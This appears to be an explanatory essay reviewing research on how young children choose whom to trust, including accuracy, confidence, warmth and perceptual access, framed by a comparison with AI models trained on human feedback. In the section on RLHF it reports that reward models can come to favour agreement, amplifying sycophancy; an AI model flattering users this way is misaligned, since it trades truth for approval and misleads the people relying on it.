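# Do young children trust accurate informants over approving ones, and do reward-trained AI models differ?

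## What is the difference between learning what is true and learning what is approved?

Children learn much of what they know from other people, including things they could never check for themselves, such as the shape of the Earth or the existence of germs. Developmental psychologists study how children decide whom to believe. For example, a four-year-old meets two adults. One smiles at her warmly but calls a spoon a duck and a bottle an apple. The other has a flat manner and names both objects correctly. The child then sees a squeegee for the first time. The warm adult says it is a toma, and the other says it is a gobi. Will the child call it a toma or a gobi?

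Children seldom have to choose between truth and approval. Kind people mostly name things correctly, and adults mostly smile at correct answers, so a child could believe the people she likes, or say whatever pleases them, and still end up with a largely true picture of the world. An observer can tell whether she is following truth or approval only when the two conflict. The same difficulty arises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's reactions to their answers.

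Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what someone tells you, taken as a source of knowledge. An informant is the person, puppet or machine that supplies it. An informant's accuracy record is the set of true and false statements a learner has observed it make. A child shows selective trust when they accept one informant's testimony more readily than another's. Epistemic vigilance is the set of capacities a listener uses to guard against misinformation, by checking who is speaking and what they are claiming.

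### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out this last idea in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a survey covering philosophy, linguistics and psychology. They offer it as an outline for further research, without a detailed argument for every part. They start from the premise that a listener gains from hearing what is true and relevant, while a speaker gains if the listener ends up thinking or doing what the speaker wanted. A false statement may serve the speaker's purpose as well as a true one. Without some defence, listeners could lose more from communication than they gained, so they argue that the ability to communicate and the ability to be vigilant must have evolved together.

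Philosophers have long disagreed about how trusting people naturally are and how trusting they should be. John Locke wrote in 1690 that having other men's opinions in our brains makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when those opinions happen to be true. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people naturally tend to believe what others tell them, just as they naturally tend to tell the truth, and that they are entitled to trust others in this way. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert later seemed to find experimental support for the view that people believe a statement before they judge whether it is true. Participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When they were distracted from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true.

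Sperber and colleagues are unconvinced, because participants in that experiment had no reason to spend effort on doubt. Learning that a Monishna is not a star had no consequences for them. Sperber and colleagues point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, where the automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements would be informative if false, such as the statement that a certain man is a good father.

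Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, which does not make it the same as distrust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can move freely among strangers because everyone pays some attention to where others are going.

Vigilance towards the source concerns whom to believe. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both vary with the situation. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but a worse one when she is selling a print herself. Judging every speaker on every topic is hard work, so people often rely on a general impression of trustworthiness, which they form very fast. In one experiment described by Sperber and colleagues, participants rated faces for trustworthiness after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings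 correlated at 0.73 with ratings that people made with no time limit. This correlation measures how stable the impression is, not whether it is correct.

Vigilance towards content concerns what to believe, regardless of who says it. Understanding a claim brings to mind some of what a listener already knows about the subject, so she may notice if the claim contradicts it. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, she can dismiss the report. If a man she took for about twenty says he is twenty-nine, she corrects her guess. The choice is harder when she is confident in both the speaker and her own belief, because she has to revise her trust or her belief.

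In the squeegee case, vigilance about content helps the child judge the speaker, and vigilance about the source helps her choose between the new names. She knows what a spoon is, so she can tell that "That's a duck" is wrong and hold the error against the speaker. She knows nothing about the squeegee, and "toma" and "gobi" fit her beliefs equally well, so she can only go by who said each one. A speaker's kindness is relevant because it is some evidence of benevolence, which is half of what makes an informant reliable, but it can't make up for not knowing the names of things.

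### The conflicting-claims task

Psychologists study this situation with a standard experiment. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of whether children and adults trust a teacher or the internet, calls it the conflicting-claims paradigm. Two informants first differ in accuracy or some other trait, then make rival claims about something the child does not know. An early version appears in *Trust in Testimony* (2004), by Koenig, Clément and Harris, where 3- and 4-year-olds heard one person name things accurately and another name them inaccurately, and could then learn new names from them.

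*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes the full procedure and is the source of the spoon, the bottle and the squeegee. The informants in the study differed only in accuracy, and the warmth is an addition. Each child watched short films of two women at a table, similar in age and looks but wearing shirts of different colours. A man put an object on the table and asked each woman in turn what it was.

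The first four clips were the familiarisation trials, which used objects that every child of that age can name. In the simplest version, one woman named all four correctly and the other named all four incorrectly. After each clip, the experimenter repeated both names and asked the child what she thought the object was called. This confirmed that the child knew the right word and so could notice the error. Pasquini and colleagues excluded the few children who chose a wrong name over a right one.

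Four test trials followed, with objects such as a toilet flapper or a sprinkler head. Before each clip, the child saw a photograph of the object and was asked which of the two women she would like to ask about its name (the "ask" question). A child who said she already knew the name was told that it was probably wrong and still had to choose. In the clip, each woman gave a different invented name. The child then heard the "endorse" question, which tests which claim she will repeat: "What do you think it's called, a danu or a modi?" Pasquini and colleagues also asked which woman was not very good at answering, to find out whether the children had noticed the difference between them.

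Several precautions rule out other explanations. The women took turns speaking first. The woman in the pink shirt was accurate for half of the children and the woman in the yellow shirt for the other half, so a preference for one color could not be mistaken for a preference for accuracy. Researchers have used the same design to compare confident speakers with hesitant ones and native accents with foreign ones. They can also set two traits against each other, as in the case of the warm but mistaken adult.

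With two answers to choose from, a child who guesses will pick the accurate informant on two of four trials on average, which is the chance level. A single child's score means little, because a guesser has a 5 in 16 chance of choosing the accurate informant at least three times. Researchers therefore test whether a group's average differs from two. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* reports that when 48 preschoolers heard a confident and a hesitant speaker, with no record of accuracy for either, they chose the confident speaker's answer on an average of 2.35 trials out of 4, or 58.8%. That is reliably above chance (p = .033), though about two in five choices still went to the hesitant speaker. When the confident speaker had a record of being wrong, the average fell to 1.62, reliably below chance.

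A score at chance is harder to interpret. The children may not care about accuracy, or they may equally have lost track of which woman was which. Pasquini and colleagues kept the women in fixed seats and named them by shirt colour to help the children tell them apart. In *Trust in Testimony*, the children who could not consistently say which informant was unreliable were also the ones who showed no preference between them.

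The larger limitation is that the child has to choose. She cannot say that she believes neither woman, or that she would have believed either alone. A child who trusts both informants, but one slightly more, gives the same answers as a child who doubts both, but one slightly less. The task therefore measures only relative trust.

Outside the laboratory, children rarely hear two rival claims in a row. They usually hear one person, often one they know well (Ronfard and Lane, 2016). *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) tested this situation with 182 children aged 3 and 4. When a previously inaccurate informant was alone, the children systematically accepted what that informant told them. When a neutral newcomer offered a rival name, they preferred the newcomer's. But when the newcomer was present and had not volunteered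 anything, they accepted the inaccurate informant's answer without asking the newcomer. So a preschooler can know which source is better and still learn from the worse one because only the worse one has offered an answer.

Endorsing a claim is also different from believing it. *The Quest for Truth* reports on children who heard an experimenter make a surprising claim and could then test it. Among those who had tested the claim and knew it was false, 29% still endorsed it with one type of experimenter and 43% with another. An "endorse" answer shows only what a child is willing to say to the person asking.

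### Training on human feedback, and an objection to it

Human feedback can change little about a language model beyond what it will say to the person asking. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Usually they then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. For RLHF, they have the model produce several answers to the same request, and people mark which answer they prefer. The developers use these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would judge any new answer and gives it a score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, while keeping it reasonably close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, contrast this with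 training in which a proof checker or a software test scores answers on whether they are correct. The reward in RLHF depends instead on what people preferred, so if they prefer to hear their own opinions confirmed, the reward model will score agreement highly.

The approval objection holds that a model trained on human feedback learns what people approve of, and that this does not teach it what is true or what words refer to. The point about words concerns referential grounding, the connection that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. Cojocariu (2023) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a language model borrows whatever connection to the world it gets from training from the human raters. A child learning the word "cat", by contrast, has already met cats and connects the word to those encounters.

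The proposed reply also appeals to children, who learn words from other people and depend on those people being right. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* gives the example of someone who points at an unknown flower and calls it a gorgeous sobralia. The listener can work out what "sobralia" means only by assuming that the speaker is competent and honest. Yet nobody concludes that children's words refer only to their parents' reactions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) make a similar comparison with adults, most of whom can think and talk about enriched uranium through a chain of testimony, without ever having been near it. They combine this comparison with teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's history of selection helps determine what it is about. If children can learn from other people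 to talk about the world, the reply goes, then the social origin of a model's feedback does not by itself prevent the model's words from being about the world.

### Three meanings of approval

The objection and the reply both depend on the word "approval", but studies of children use that word or similar ones for quite different situations.

One type of informant is a kind or familiar adult, such as one who smiles at the child before telling her something, or her own teacher. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, for instance, compared a familiar informant with an unfamiliar one. Preferring the familiar person need not be irrational. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* distinguishes between trust inferred from evidence about what a speaker knows and intends, and trust based on interpersonal reasons. A child might believe her teacher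 on either basis.

Another kind of informant praises the learner's work. For example, an adult tells a child that her drawing is wonderful, and later tells her the name of a tool. The praise can be accurate or inaccurate, so the child can check it. If the adult praises every drawing regardless of quality (overpraise), a vigilant child might trust the adult's judgment of drawings less, or might enjoy the praise and trust the adult more. Some experiments only partly fit this category. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, preschoolers watched animated teachers praise or reward other children, so the children deciding whom to trust had received no praise themselves.

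In the remaining situation, approval is a reward for what the learner says. Someone else judges the child, whereas in the other two situations the child judges an informant. Suppose a child calls the squeegee a "toma" and an adult smiles. The adult has given her only indirect information about squeegees, and the question is whether the smile makes her say "toma" again. RLHF fits this situation because raters approve or disapprove of the model's own answers.

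Evidence about one of these situations cannot replace evidence about another. A child who accepts a familiar teacher's name for a squeegee may not be swayed by a stranger's praise for saying "toma". Another child may say "toma" to please an adult but still think the object is a gobi.

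## Do children keep track of who has been right?

By the age of four, most children trust people who have been right over people who have been wrong, so it makes sense to ask whether kindness or praise can outweigh accuracy. Three-year-olds favor the accurate person in some experiments but not in others that look no harder, and the pattern of their failures gives some idea of what they are keeping track of.

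### Speakers who are wrong and speakers who don't know

In *Trust in Testimony*, the 3- and 4-year-olds who could consistently tell the two informants apart preferred the accurate one's names for new objects. Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*. In the first, an accurate and an inaccurate speaker gave conflicting names for new objects. Only the 4-year-olds predicted that the accurate speaker would be right again, chose to ask that speaker and accepted that speaker's names. In the second, one speaker admitted to not knowing the names of familiar objects, and both age groups preferred the speaker who knew them. The third showed that the preference extends to nonverbal information.

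Three-year-olds did better with the ignorant speaker, which is odd because someone who calls a ball a shoe gives a child more reason for caution than someone who says "I don't know". Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds understand ignorance but not yet false belief, so they can't make sense of a person who keeps getting names wrong.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this explanation with a crayon box that turned out to contain birthday candles. They put the candles back, closed the box and asked each child what a friend who had never seen it would think was inside. Most three-year-olds thought the friend would say candles. If children had to understand false beliefs before they could distrust a speaker for naming things wrongly, the ones who failed this test should have trusted both women equally. But when one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, the eighteen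 children who got every question about the box wrong still averaged 7 correct choices out of 10, where guessing would give 5. Pasquini and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because their box test was hard (even the four-year-olds performed at chance) and other researchers had found a link between false-belief understanding and performance on a similar trust task.

The three-year-olds in this study also succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. Besides keeping each woman in the same seat and referring to the women by shirt colour, Pasquini and colleagues had each woman name four familiar objects instead of three. They made all these changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped, but the most likely explanation is that the earlier three-year-olds had trouble remembering which woman was which.

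### How much a single mistake matters

People are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman was right. In their first experiment, children saw three pairs of women: 100% versus 0% correct, 100% versus 25%, and 75% versus 0%. A second experiment, with different children, repeated the 75% versus 0% pair and added 75% versus 25%.

The pairs distinguish three ways a child might decide whom to trust. A child who trusts anyone who has been right at least once can't choose between a woman who was right 100% of the time and one who was right 25% of the time, because both have been right about something. A child who distrusts anyone who has been wrong at least once can't choose between women who were right 75% and 0% of the time, because both have made mistakes. A child who counts how often each woman was right should be able to pick the more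 accurate one in every pair.

To see how strongly the evidence favours the more accurate woman in each pair, suppose a learner starts by treating every rate of accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each woman (a uniform prior). After the learner has heard a woman make *k* true claims out of four, the probability that her next claim is true is (*k* + 1)/6. That gives 5/6 for a woman with four true claims, 4/6 for three, 2/6 for one and 1/6 for none.

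Now the women give different names for a new object, and the learner assumes that exactly one name is right. If *p* is the probability for the better woman and *q* the probability for the worse one, the odds in favour of the better woman are

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

For 100% against 25%, the odds are (5/6 × 4/6) divided by (2/6 × 1/6), or 10 to 1. For 75% against 0%, they are (4/6 × 5/6) divided by (1/6 × 2/6), also 10 to 1. The table lists these odds next to the percentage of the time that children chose the more accurate woman. An asterisk marks a percentage that is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing.

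| Accuracy of the two women | Odds for an ideal learner | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% | 25 to 1 | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% | 10 to 1 | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% v 0% (first experiment) | 10 to 1 | 61%* | 50%* | 85% | 80% |
| 75% v 0% (second experiment) | 10 to 1 | 58%* | 55%* | 72% | 69% |
| 75% v 25% | 4 to 1 | 49%* | 51%* | 53%* | 62% |

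The two middle pairs are equally easy for the ideal learner, but three-year-olds passed only the one in which one woman was always right. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting a person after one mistake. When the experimenter asked which woman in the 75% against 0% pair was "not very good" at answering, some children objected that both were not very good, which fits this conclusion. Pasquini and colleagues wondered whether the wording had confused the children, so in the second experiment they asked about each woman separately. The three-year-olds still did no better than chance with that pair.

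The evidence for this rule is weaker than the pass and fail marks suggest. On the "ask" question, three-year-olds scored almost the same with the two middle pairs (65% and 61%). The difference between the pairs is clearer in which name the children accepted, and clearest when they had to say who was not very good (85% against 48%). One result also contradicts the rule. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, three-year-olds correctly said who was better at answering 68% of the time, which is above chance. They could not have done that if they had distrusted both women equally. Pasquini and colleagues say they cannot explain this result.

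A child who counts both right and wrong answers could also produce much the same pattern if she expects people to be right. Suppose she treats each new woman as if the woman had already made eight true claims and no false ones. The odds for the four pairs are then about 7, 5, 3 and 2 to 1. The middle pairs are no longer equal, because one mistake by an otherwise perfect woman now lowers her odds more than one correct answer raises the odds of a woman who is otherwise always wrong. Eight is arbitrary, but any number above zero puts the middle pairs in this order. So three-year-olds may use an all-or-nothing rule, or they may count and have high expectations, and the results from these four pairs can't show which.

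Four-year-olds favored the more accurate speaker in every pair, although in the closest pair they did so only when choosing which name to accept, not when choosing whom to ask. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) later tested 72 four-year-olds with two of these pairs, 100% against 0% accuracy and 75% against 25%, and the children accepted the more accurate speaker's names in both. Children may be counting each speaker's mistakes or following the proportion of her claims that are true. To find out which, Pasquini and colleagues proposed using speakers with different records, including one who is right four times out of eight and one who is right zero times out of four. A child who follows proportions should prefer the first of these two, while a child who counts only mistakes should see no difference, since each has made four.

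Four-year-olds find it harder to tell who is more accurate when both informants are wrong but one is less wrong. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies of this kind, with 374 children aged 4 to 7. The four-year-olds were at chance on every measure. Seven-year-olds identified the more accurate informant 88% of the time but accepted that informant's answer only 59% of the time, so even children well past preschool evidently don't always act on their judgment of who is more accurate.

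In *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective word learning even in the youngest samples. In their analysis, children come to understand only later that a person's competence is a reason to rely on them.

### Does being right earn trust?

Both explanations of the three-year-olds' choices assume that children start with some trust in a stranger. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, examined this by adding a woman who was neither right nor wrong. When a man asked her to name a spoon, she said something like "Let me take a look at that". Each of 131 children in and around Lincoln, England, saw one of three pairs: this neutral woman with an accurate woman, the neutral woman with an inaccurate woman, or the accurate woman with the inaccurate one. The children then answered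 11 questions about whom to ask, whose names for objects to accept and how good each woman was. Guessing would give an average score of 5.5.

Three-year-olds avoided a woman who had made mistakes, but trusted a woman who had been right little or no more than a neutral one. They averaged 7.55 with the accurate and inaccurate women, and 7.05 with the inaccurate and neutral women. Their average of 6.00 with the accurate and neutral women was not reliably above chance. Four-year-olds were above chance with all three pairs, and averaged 8.00 with the accurate and neutral women.

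The child with high expectations would behave much like these three-year-olds. After one woman makes four mistakes, the child favours the neutral woman over her by 5 to 1. After one woman gives four correct answers, the child favours her over the neutral woman by only about 1.4 to 1, because the child expected both women to be right. A learner with no expectations would favour the same women by 5 to 1 in both cases.

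Corriveau and colleagues point out a weakness in their design. The man had asked for a name, so a woman who only wanted to look at the object may have seemed unhelpful. That would have given the children another reason to prefer the accurate woman, which makes the three-year-olds' indifference more striking. It also makes the four-year-olds' success harder to interpret, since they may have liked the accurate woman just because she answered.

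In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) tested how children weigh being right against being useful. In their first study, 115 children aged about 4 to 11 in the Paris area watched two animal puppets talk about invented words. One puppet said "A dibleur is a dibleur", which is true whatever a dibleur is. The other said "A dibleur is a bird", which the children could not check. Later the puppets gave different names for unfamiliar objects.

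The children preferred the puppet who had said something informative, and 98 of 114 said it was better at explaining things. Their answers about the dibleur itself are weak evidence, because the other puppet's answer to what a dibleur is, "a dibleur", only repeated the word. The later naming trials are more convincing because both puppets gave a real answer, so the children had only the puppets' earlier behaviour to go by. Children of every age still preferred to ask the informative puppet, and from about five they reliably accepted its names.

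This preference disappeared when the informative puppet was plainly wrong. Bernard and colleagues tested a second group of 110 children with familiar words, so that one puppet said things like "A shoe is a shoe" and the other said things like "A bird is a shoe". When these children later needed names for new objects, they trusted the puppet that had stated the obvious. So children care about how informative a speaker is, not just how many true statements the speaker has made. They will accept information from someone whose accuracy is unknown, but they stop trusting that person after obvious errors.

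Bernard and colleagues think children assume that someone who says more knows more. In a second study, 159 children judged which of two characters knew more about a new word. They chose the one who said that dibleurs are "birds with a very long yellow beak" over one who said only that they are birds. They also chose that character over one who said that dibleurs are birds with eyes and a beak, so they were not just choosing the longer sentence. The assumption is reasonable when a child has no other evidence, but it lets a speaker who makes up details seem knowledgeable until the child can check them.

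### A week later, and against a confident speaker

A child could pass all these tests by remembering the women's mistakes for a few minutes. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, therefore tested 44 children immediately, a day later and a week later, without giving them more evidence of who was accurate. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 78% of the time at first, 71% after a day and 67% after a week. The figures for four-year-olds were 80%, 83% and 78%, and all six figures were above chance.

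The experimenter had asked these children at every session which woman was better, and the question might have prompted them to use what they remembered. Corriveau and Harris repeated the experiment with 42 other children and asked the question only at the end. The preference still lasted, although it was stronger after four days than after a week. The children therefore seem to have formed a view of the woman who gave the wrong names, and probably had not taken her mistakes for a passing joke.

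Judging who is accurate is harder when the inaccurate speaker sounds confident, because confident speakers often do know more. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues had one woman announce "Oh, I know!" and then say that whales live in the ground. Another shrugged, said "I guess" and correctly said that they live in the water. The women then disagreed about animals the children did not know, with the first still confident and the second still hesitant. The children's overall preference for the hesitant but accurate woman came almost entirely from the older ones. Children up to about five years and one month sided with the confident woman 49% of the time, and older children did so 32% of the time.

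When asked afterwards, 35 of the 48 children remembered who had been right, and those who did not were spread fairly evenly across the ages, so the younger children had not simply forgotten. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues suggest that younger children may not know whether confidence or past accuracy is the better guide, or may know but find a confident manner hard to ignore. They also describe an earlier experiment in which two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Adults later believed the second witness. Five- and six-year-olds believed the one who was always confident, and so did adults who were distracted.

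### When a stranger asks a child to come along

A child who learns the wrong name for a sprinkler head loses nothing. The psychologist Kang Lee, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, recalls being reassured by the laboratory results and then shocked by a television programme in which every child walked away with a stranger. Lee and colleagues later tested 240 children aged 3 to 6 in China and reported the results in *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (2020).

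A researcher the child knew took the child to the school playground, made an excuse to leave, and told the child to stay there. A stranger came up and mentioned personal details, such as the names of the child's mother and teacher. For half of the children, these details were wrong. The stranger then invited the child to come and get a gift.

*Stranger Danger*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that when the stranger was a woman, 80% of the younger children went with her if her details were right and 73% if they were wrong. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, the figures were 77% and 44%. When the stranger was a man, about half of the children refused, whether or not his details were right.

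Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, repeated the test in a kindergarten classroom, where 60 children met a female stranger and another 60 met a male one. The stranger named the child's parents and offered a gift from a car outside. The results with the woman were similar. Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, 47% left with her when the names were right and only one child did when they were wrong, while the 3- and 4-year-olds showed no reliable difference. With the man, four of the older children left when the names were right and one when they were wrong, but more of the younger children left when the names were wrong (11 against 7). Mou and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered with both strangers, but each group had only about 15 children, and the difference of three among the older children with the man could easily be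 chance.

Lee concludes that laboratory studies make children look more capable than they are. Lee may be right, but the stakes are not the only difference between the playground and the laboratory. On the playground, the child has only one informant, and preschoolers often accept what an inaccurate informant tells them when nobody offers an alternative. The child may also want the gift or feel she should obey an adult, without having decided the stranger is reliable.

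A stranger's accuracy is a poor reason to go with her. Knowing the mother's name shows that she is well informed, but it is little evidence of what she intends. Mou and colleagues note that abductors often use correct details to win a child's trust. The older children who refused the mistaken woman made good use of her errors, but the 77% who went with the well-informed one gave accuracy too much weight.

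Safety lessons predicted refusal better than accuracy did in the study by Mou and colleagues. All 34 children who refused to go with the man had learned about the danger at home and at kindergarten, compared with 6 of the 23 who left. Older children may have had more of these lessons, though, and the analysis does not separate the effect of the lessons from that of age. In a small experiment with 47 three-year-olds, Li et al. (2026) found that training children to think about what other people know and want made them less likely to leave with a stranger.

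## Do children reason about how a speaker could know?

A child who trusts the woman who called a spoon a spoon may have inferred that the woman knows the names of things. But the child may just be keeping track of who has been right, without considering why. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Identifying unreliable informants*, compare this to listening to two speaking clocks, one always right and the other always wrong. A listener can learn to ignore the second clock without knowing why it is wrong.

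A child who thinks about what a speaker could know and a child who merely thinks well of one speaker choose the same woman in a conflicting-claims task, so the task cannot distinguish them if the speakers differ only in accuracy. The difference between the children affects whether kindness can stand in for accuracy. The first child has little reason to treat a smile as evidence about the names of tools, while the second could have formed a good impression from a smile as easily as from a correct name.

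Psychologists separate the two by varying how a speaker got her information. They often vary her perceptual access, meaning whether she has seen, touched or heard what she is talking about.

### Who looked and who felt

Preschoolers know that a person who looks into a box learns what is inside. When asked which of two people knows the contents, they typically name the one who looked, according to Wiebe, Granata and Lane (2021) in *Minds and Messages*. They also understand that people can learn things by hearing.

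The psychologist Elizabeth Robinson and her colleagues studied whether children use this understanding when they decide what to believe. In one of their games, the experimenter secretly puts one of two toys into a tunnel. The toys differ only in colour or only in hardness. A player can either look at the toy through a window or reach in and feel it. If the toys are a red cat and a blue cat, a child who has only felt the one in the tunnel has to guess its colour.

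In *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds*, Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo (2011) summarise results showing that 3- and 4-year-olds tended to believe what an experimenter said about a toy's colour if she had looked at the toy, and to disregard her if she had only felt it. When she told them how soft the toy was, they tended to believe her if she had felt it and to disregard her if she had only looked. So they were not just trusting anyone who had been near the toy.

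In the first of five experiments by Robinson and colleagues, 150 children aged 3 to 6 guessed which of three toys was in a box. The experimenter either looked inside or said she would just guess, and marked her answer on a strip of photographs. Each child then chose an answer on behalf of a puppet, so that children could change their minds without embarrassment. When the strip stayed in full view, the youngest children copied the experimenter's answer on an average of 1.15 out of 2 trials when she had looked and 0.52 when she had not. In the next age group, mostly 4-year-olds, the averages were 1.65 and 0.50.

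Other children had to stand up and look over a barrier to see the strip. They did so more often when the experimenter had looked in the box (for the youngest, an average of 0.70 times out of 2, against 0.26 when the experimenter had not looked).

The game may have taught the children some of this. During the warm-up, the experimenter told them, "I've had a look inside, so I know the right answer." She also opened the box after every trial, and made sure that she was always right after looking and always wrong after guessing.

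In later experiments, the experimenter either looked inside the box or did not, then gave her suggestion only if the child asked for it. Even 4- and 5-year-olds were no more likely to ask for her suggestion, or to trust it, when she had looked. This is surprising because children ask questions from about the age of two. Robinson and colleagues conclude that young children may ask questions before they understand when the answers are likely to be accurate.

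### Excusing an earlier mistake

An accuracy record can mislead when the speaker had no way of knowing the answer. Someone who has only felt a toy will often get its colour wrong. A child who only counts errors will still doubt her after she has seen the toy, even though her earlier mistakes are no reason to.

*Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) tested this with the tunnel game and 67 children aged 3 to 6. A monkey puppet misidentified three toys in a row. For some children, it had the wrong kind of access each time, such as feeling a toy that differed only in colour, while for the others it had the right kind but was still wrong. The rules required both players to answer even when they could only guess, so the monkey was not being careless.

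On the two test trials, the child had to guess. The monkey, which now had the right kind of access, then contradicted her. Of the 35 children who had seen excusable errors, 25 accepted the monkey's answer both times. Only 11 of the 32 who had seen unexplained errors did so, and that group's answers looked like guesses that ignored the monkey. The younger and older children did not differ.

Children will even give up a well-founded expectation for an informant whose earlier mistakes were excusable. In *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?* (2009), Robinson and Nurmsoo showed 97 children aged 3 to 5 a building-block box, a cereal box and a DVD case, each with a toy cat inside. A puppet called Dexter then said what he thought was in each one. For some children, he saw only the outsides and said blocks, cereal and a DVD. For the others, he looked inside and said a horse, a frog and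 a cow. Finally, he looked into a crayon box and contradicted what the child expected to find there. Of the children who had seen him make mistakes without looking inside, 57% believed him, compared with 20% of those who had seen him make mistakes after looking.

This comparison is flawed because the Dexter with an excuse for his earlier mistakes usually said "crayons", a likely thing to find in a crayon box, while the other Dexter said "fish". But some children in both groups had expected crayons, and all of them heard "fish". Among these children, 17 of 24 believed the Dexter with an excuse and 3 of 11 believed the one without, so the likelihood of the answer cannot explain the whole difference.

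Robinson and Nurmsoo also asked the children why Dexter had been wrong. Of those who mentioned the pictures on the boxes, 75% had believed him, compared with 41% of the rest. A standard test of false-belief understanding did not predict who would believe him. Perhaps children's trust depends more on whether they think of the excuse at the time than on whether they could work it out if asked. *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* (Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) cites an experiment by Brosseau-Liard and Birch (2011) as further evidence that children regain trust in someone who was wrong before but now has the right information.

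The blindfold experiments in *Identifying unreliable informants* gave the opposite result. Children watched videos of two speakers naming familiar objects. In the first experiment, one speaker was always right and the other always wrong, and for some children the inaccurate speaker wore a blindfold. Both speakers could see when they later gave different names for a new object. The 4- and 5-year-olds chose the accurate speaker's name on an average of 1.54 out of 2 trials when the inaccurate speaker had been able to see all along, and 1.33 when that speaker had worn the blindfold. The difference was not reliable. This is weak evidence against such reasoning, because the accurate speaker was the safer choice either way.

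The second experiment removed that problem by making both speakers wrong about everything. One wore a blindfold, and the other looked at a ball and called it a plate. A child who thinks about what each speaker could see should prefer the blindfolded one. But the 148 children, aged 3 to 7, chose the name given by the speaker who had worn the blindfold just 50% of the time in the two younger groups and 53% among the 6- and 7-year-olds. In a third experiment, both speakers first answered a question correctly with their eyes uncovered, and another 28 children still had no preference.

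When the experimenter asked the 6- and 7-year-olds about the blindfolded speaker's errors, 82% said that the speaker could not see, but the children did not use this knowledge when choosing a name.

Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that explaining a past mistake and predicting a future one may be separate processes, which young children do not connect. They find this less plausible for 7-year-olds. The videos may also be too strange, since nobody in them reacts when an adult calls a ball a plate. Children may treat people who behave so mechanically like machines. They may also be more careful about an object's name, which they will keep using, than about which toy is in a box at the moment.

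The experiments also give children different alternatives to trusting the speaker. A child who rejects the monkey's answer in the tunnel game has to guess blindly, while a child watching the videos can accept another adult's answer. The speakers also need different kinds of knowledge. Anyone who looks at a toy can learn its colour, but taking off a blindfold does not teach anyone the name of a strange object. This is a reason to be cautious about the blindfolded speaker, but hardly a reason to rate her no higher than someone who can see a ball and calls it a plate.

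### Right answers from someone who does not know

A speaker can also be right without knowing much. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, Einav and Robinson (2011) had two puppets name pictures of familiar animals. Both were right every time, but one answered alone and the other always got help from a teddy bear. The experimenter then took the bear away, gave the child a picture of a mongoose, and let the child choose which puppet to ask about it, according to *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

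Three-year-olds chose the two puppets equally often. Four- and five-year-olds more often chose the one that had answered without help, and in a second study 4-year-olds were also more likely to believe what that puppet told them. The number of right answers doesn't explain this preference, because both puppets had given the same number. But a puppet that always needs help also seems less capable in general, so the children may have preferred the more impressive puppet without thinking about where its answers came from.

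Aboody and colleagues matched their informants more closely, varying only the order in which they spoke and looked. An experimenter told 4- and 5-year-olds that one of two puppets had peeked under three cups, each with a toy animal underneath. Both puppets then correctly named the animals under two of the cups. One said "There's a hippo under this cup" and then lifted the cup and looked, while the other lifted the cup and looked before saying the same thing.

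Of 64 children, 69% said that the puppet who spoke first had peeked, and 75% said that he knew what was under the third cup. In a later experiment, the two puppets disagreed about the third cup. The children preferred the answer of the puppet who had spoken before looking, even though nobody had asked them who had peeked or who knew. The puppets had been equally accurate, and neither had needed help. This is the best evidence that preschoolers can infer what someone knows from what that person does and use the inference to decide whom to believe.

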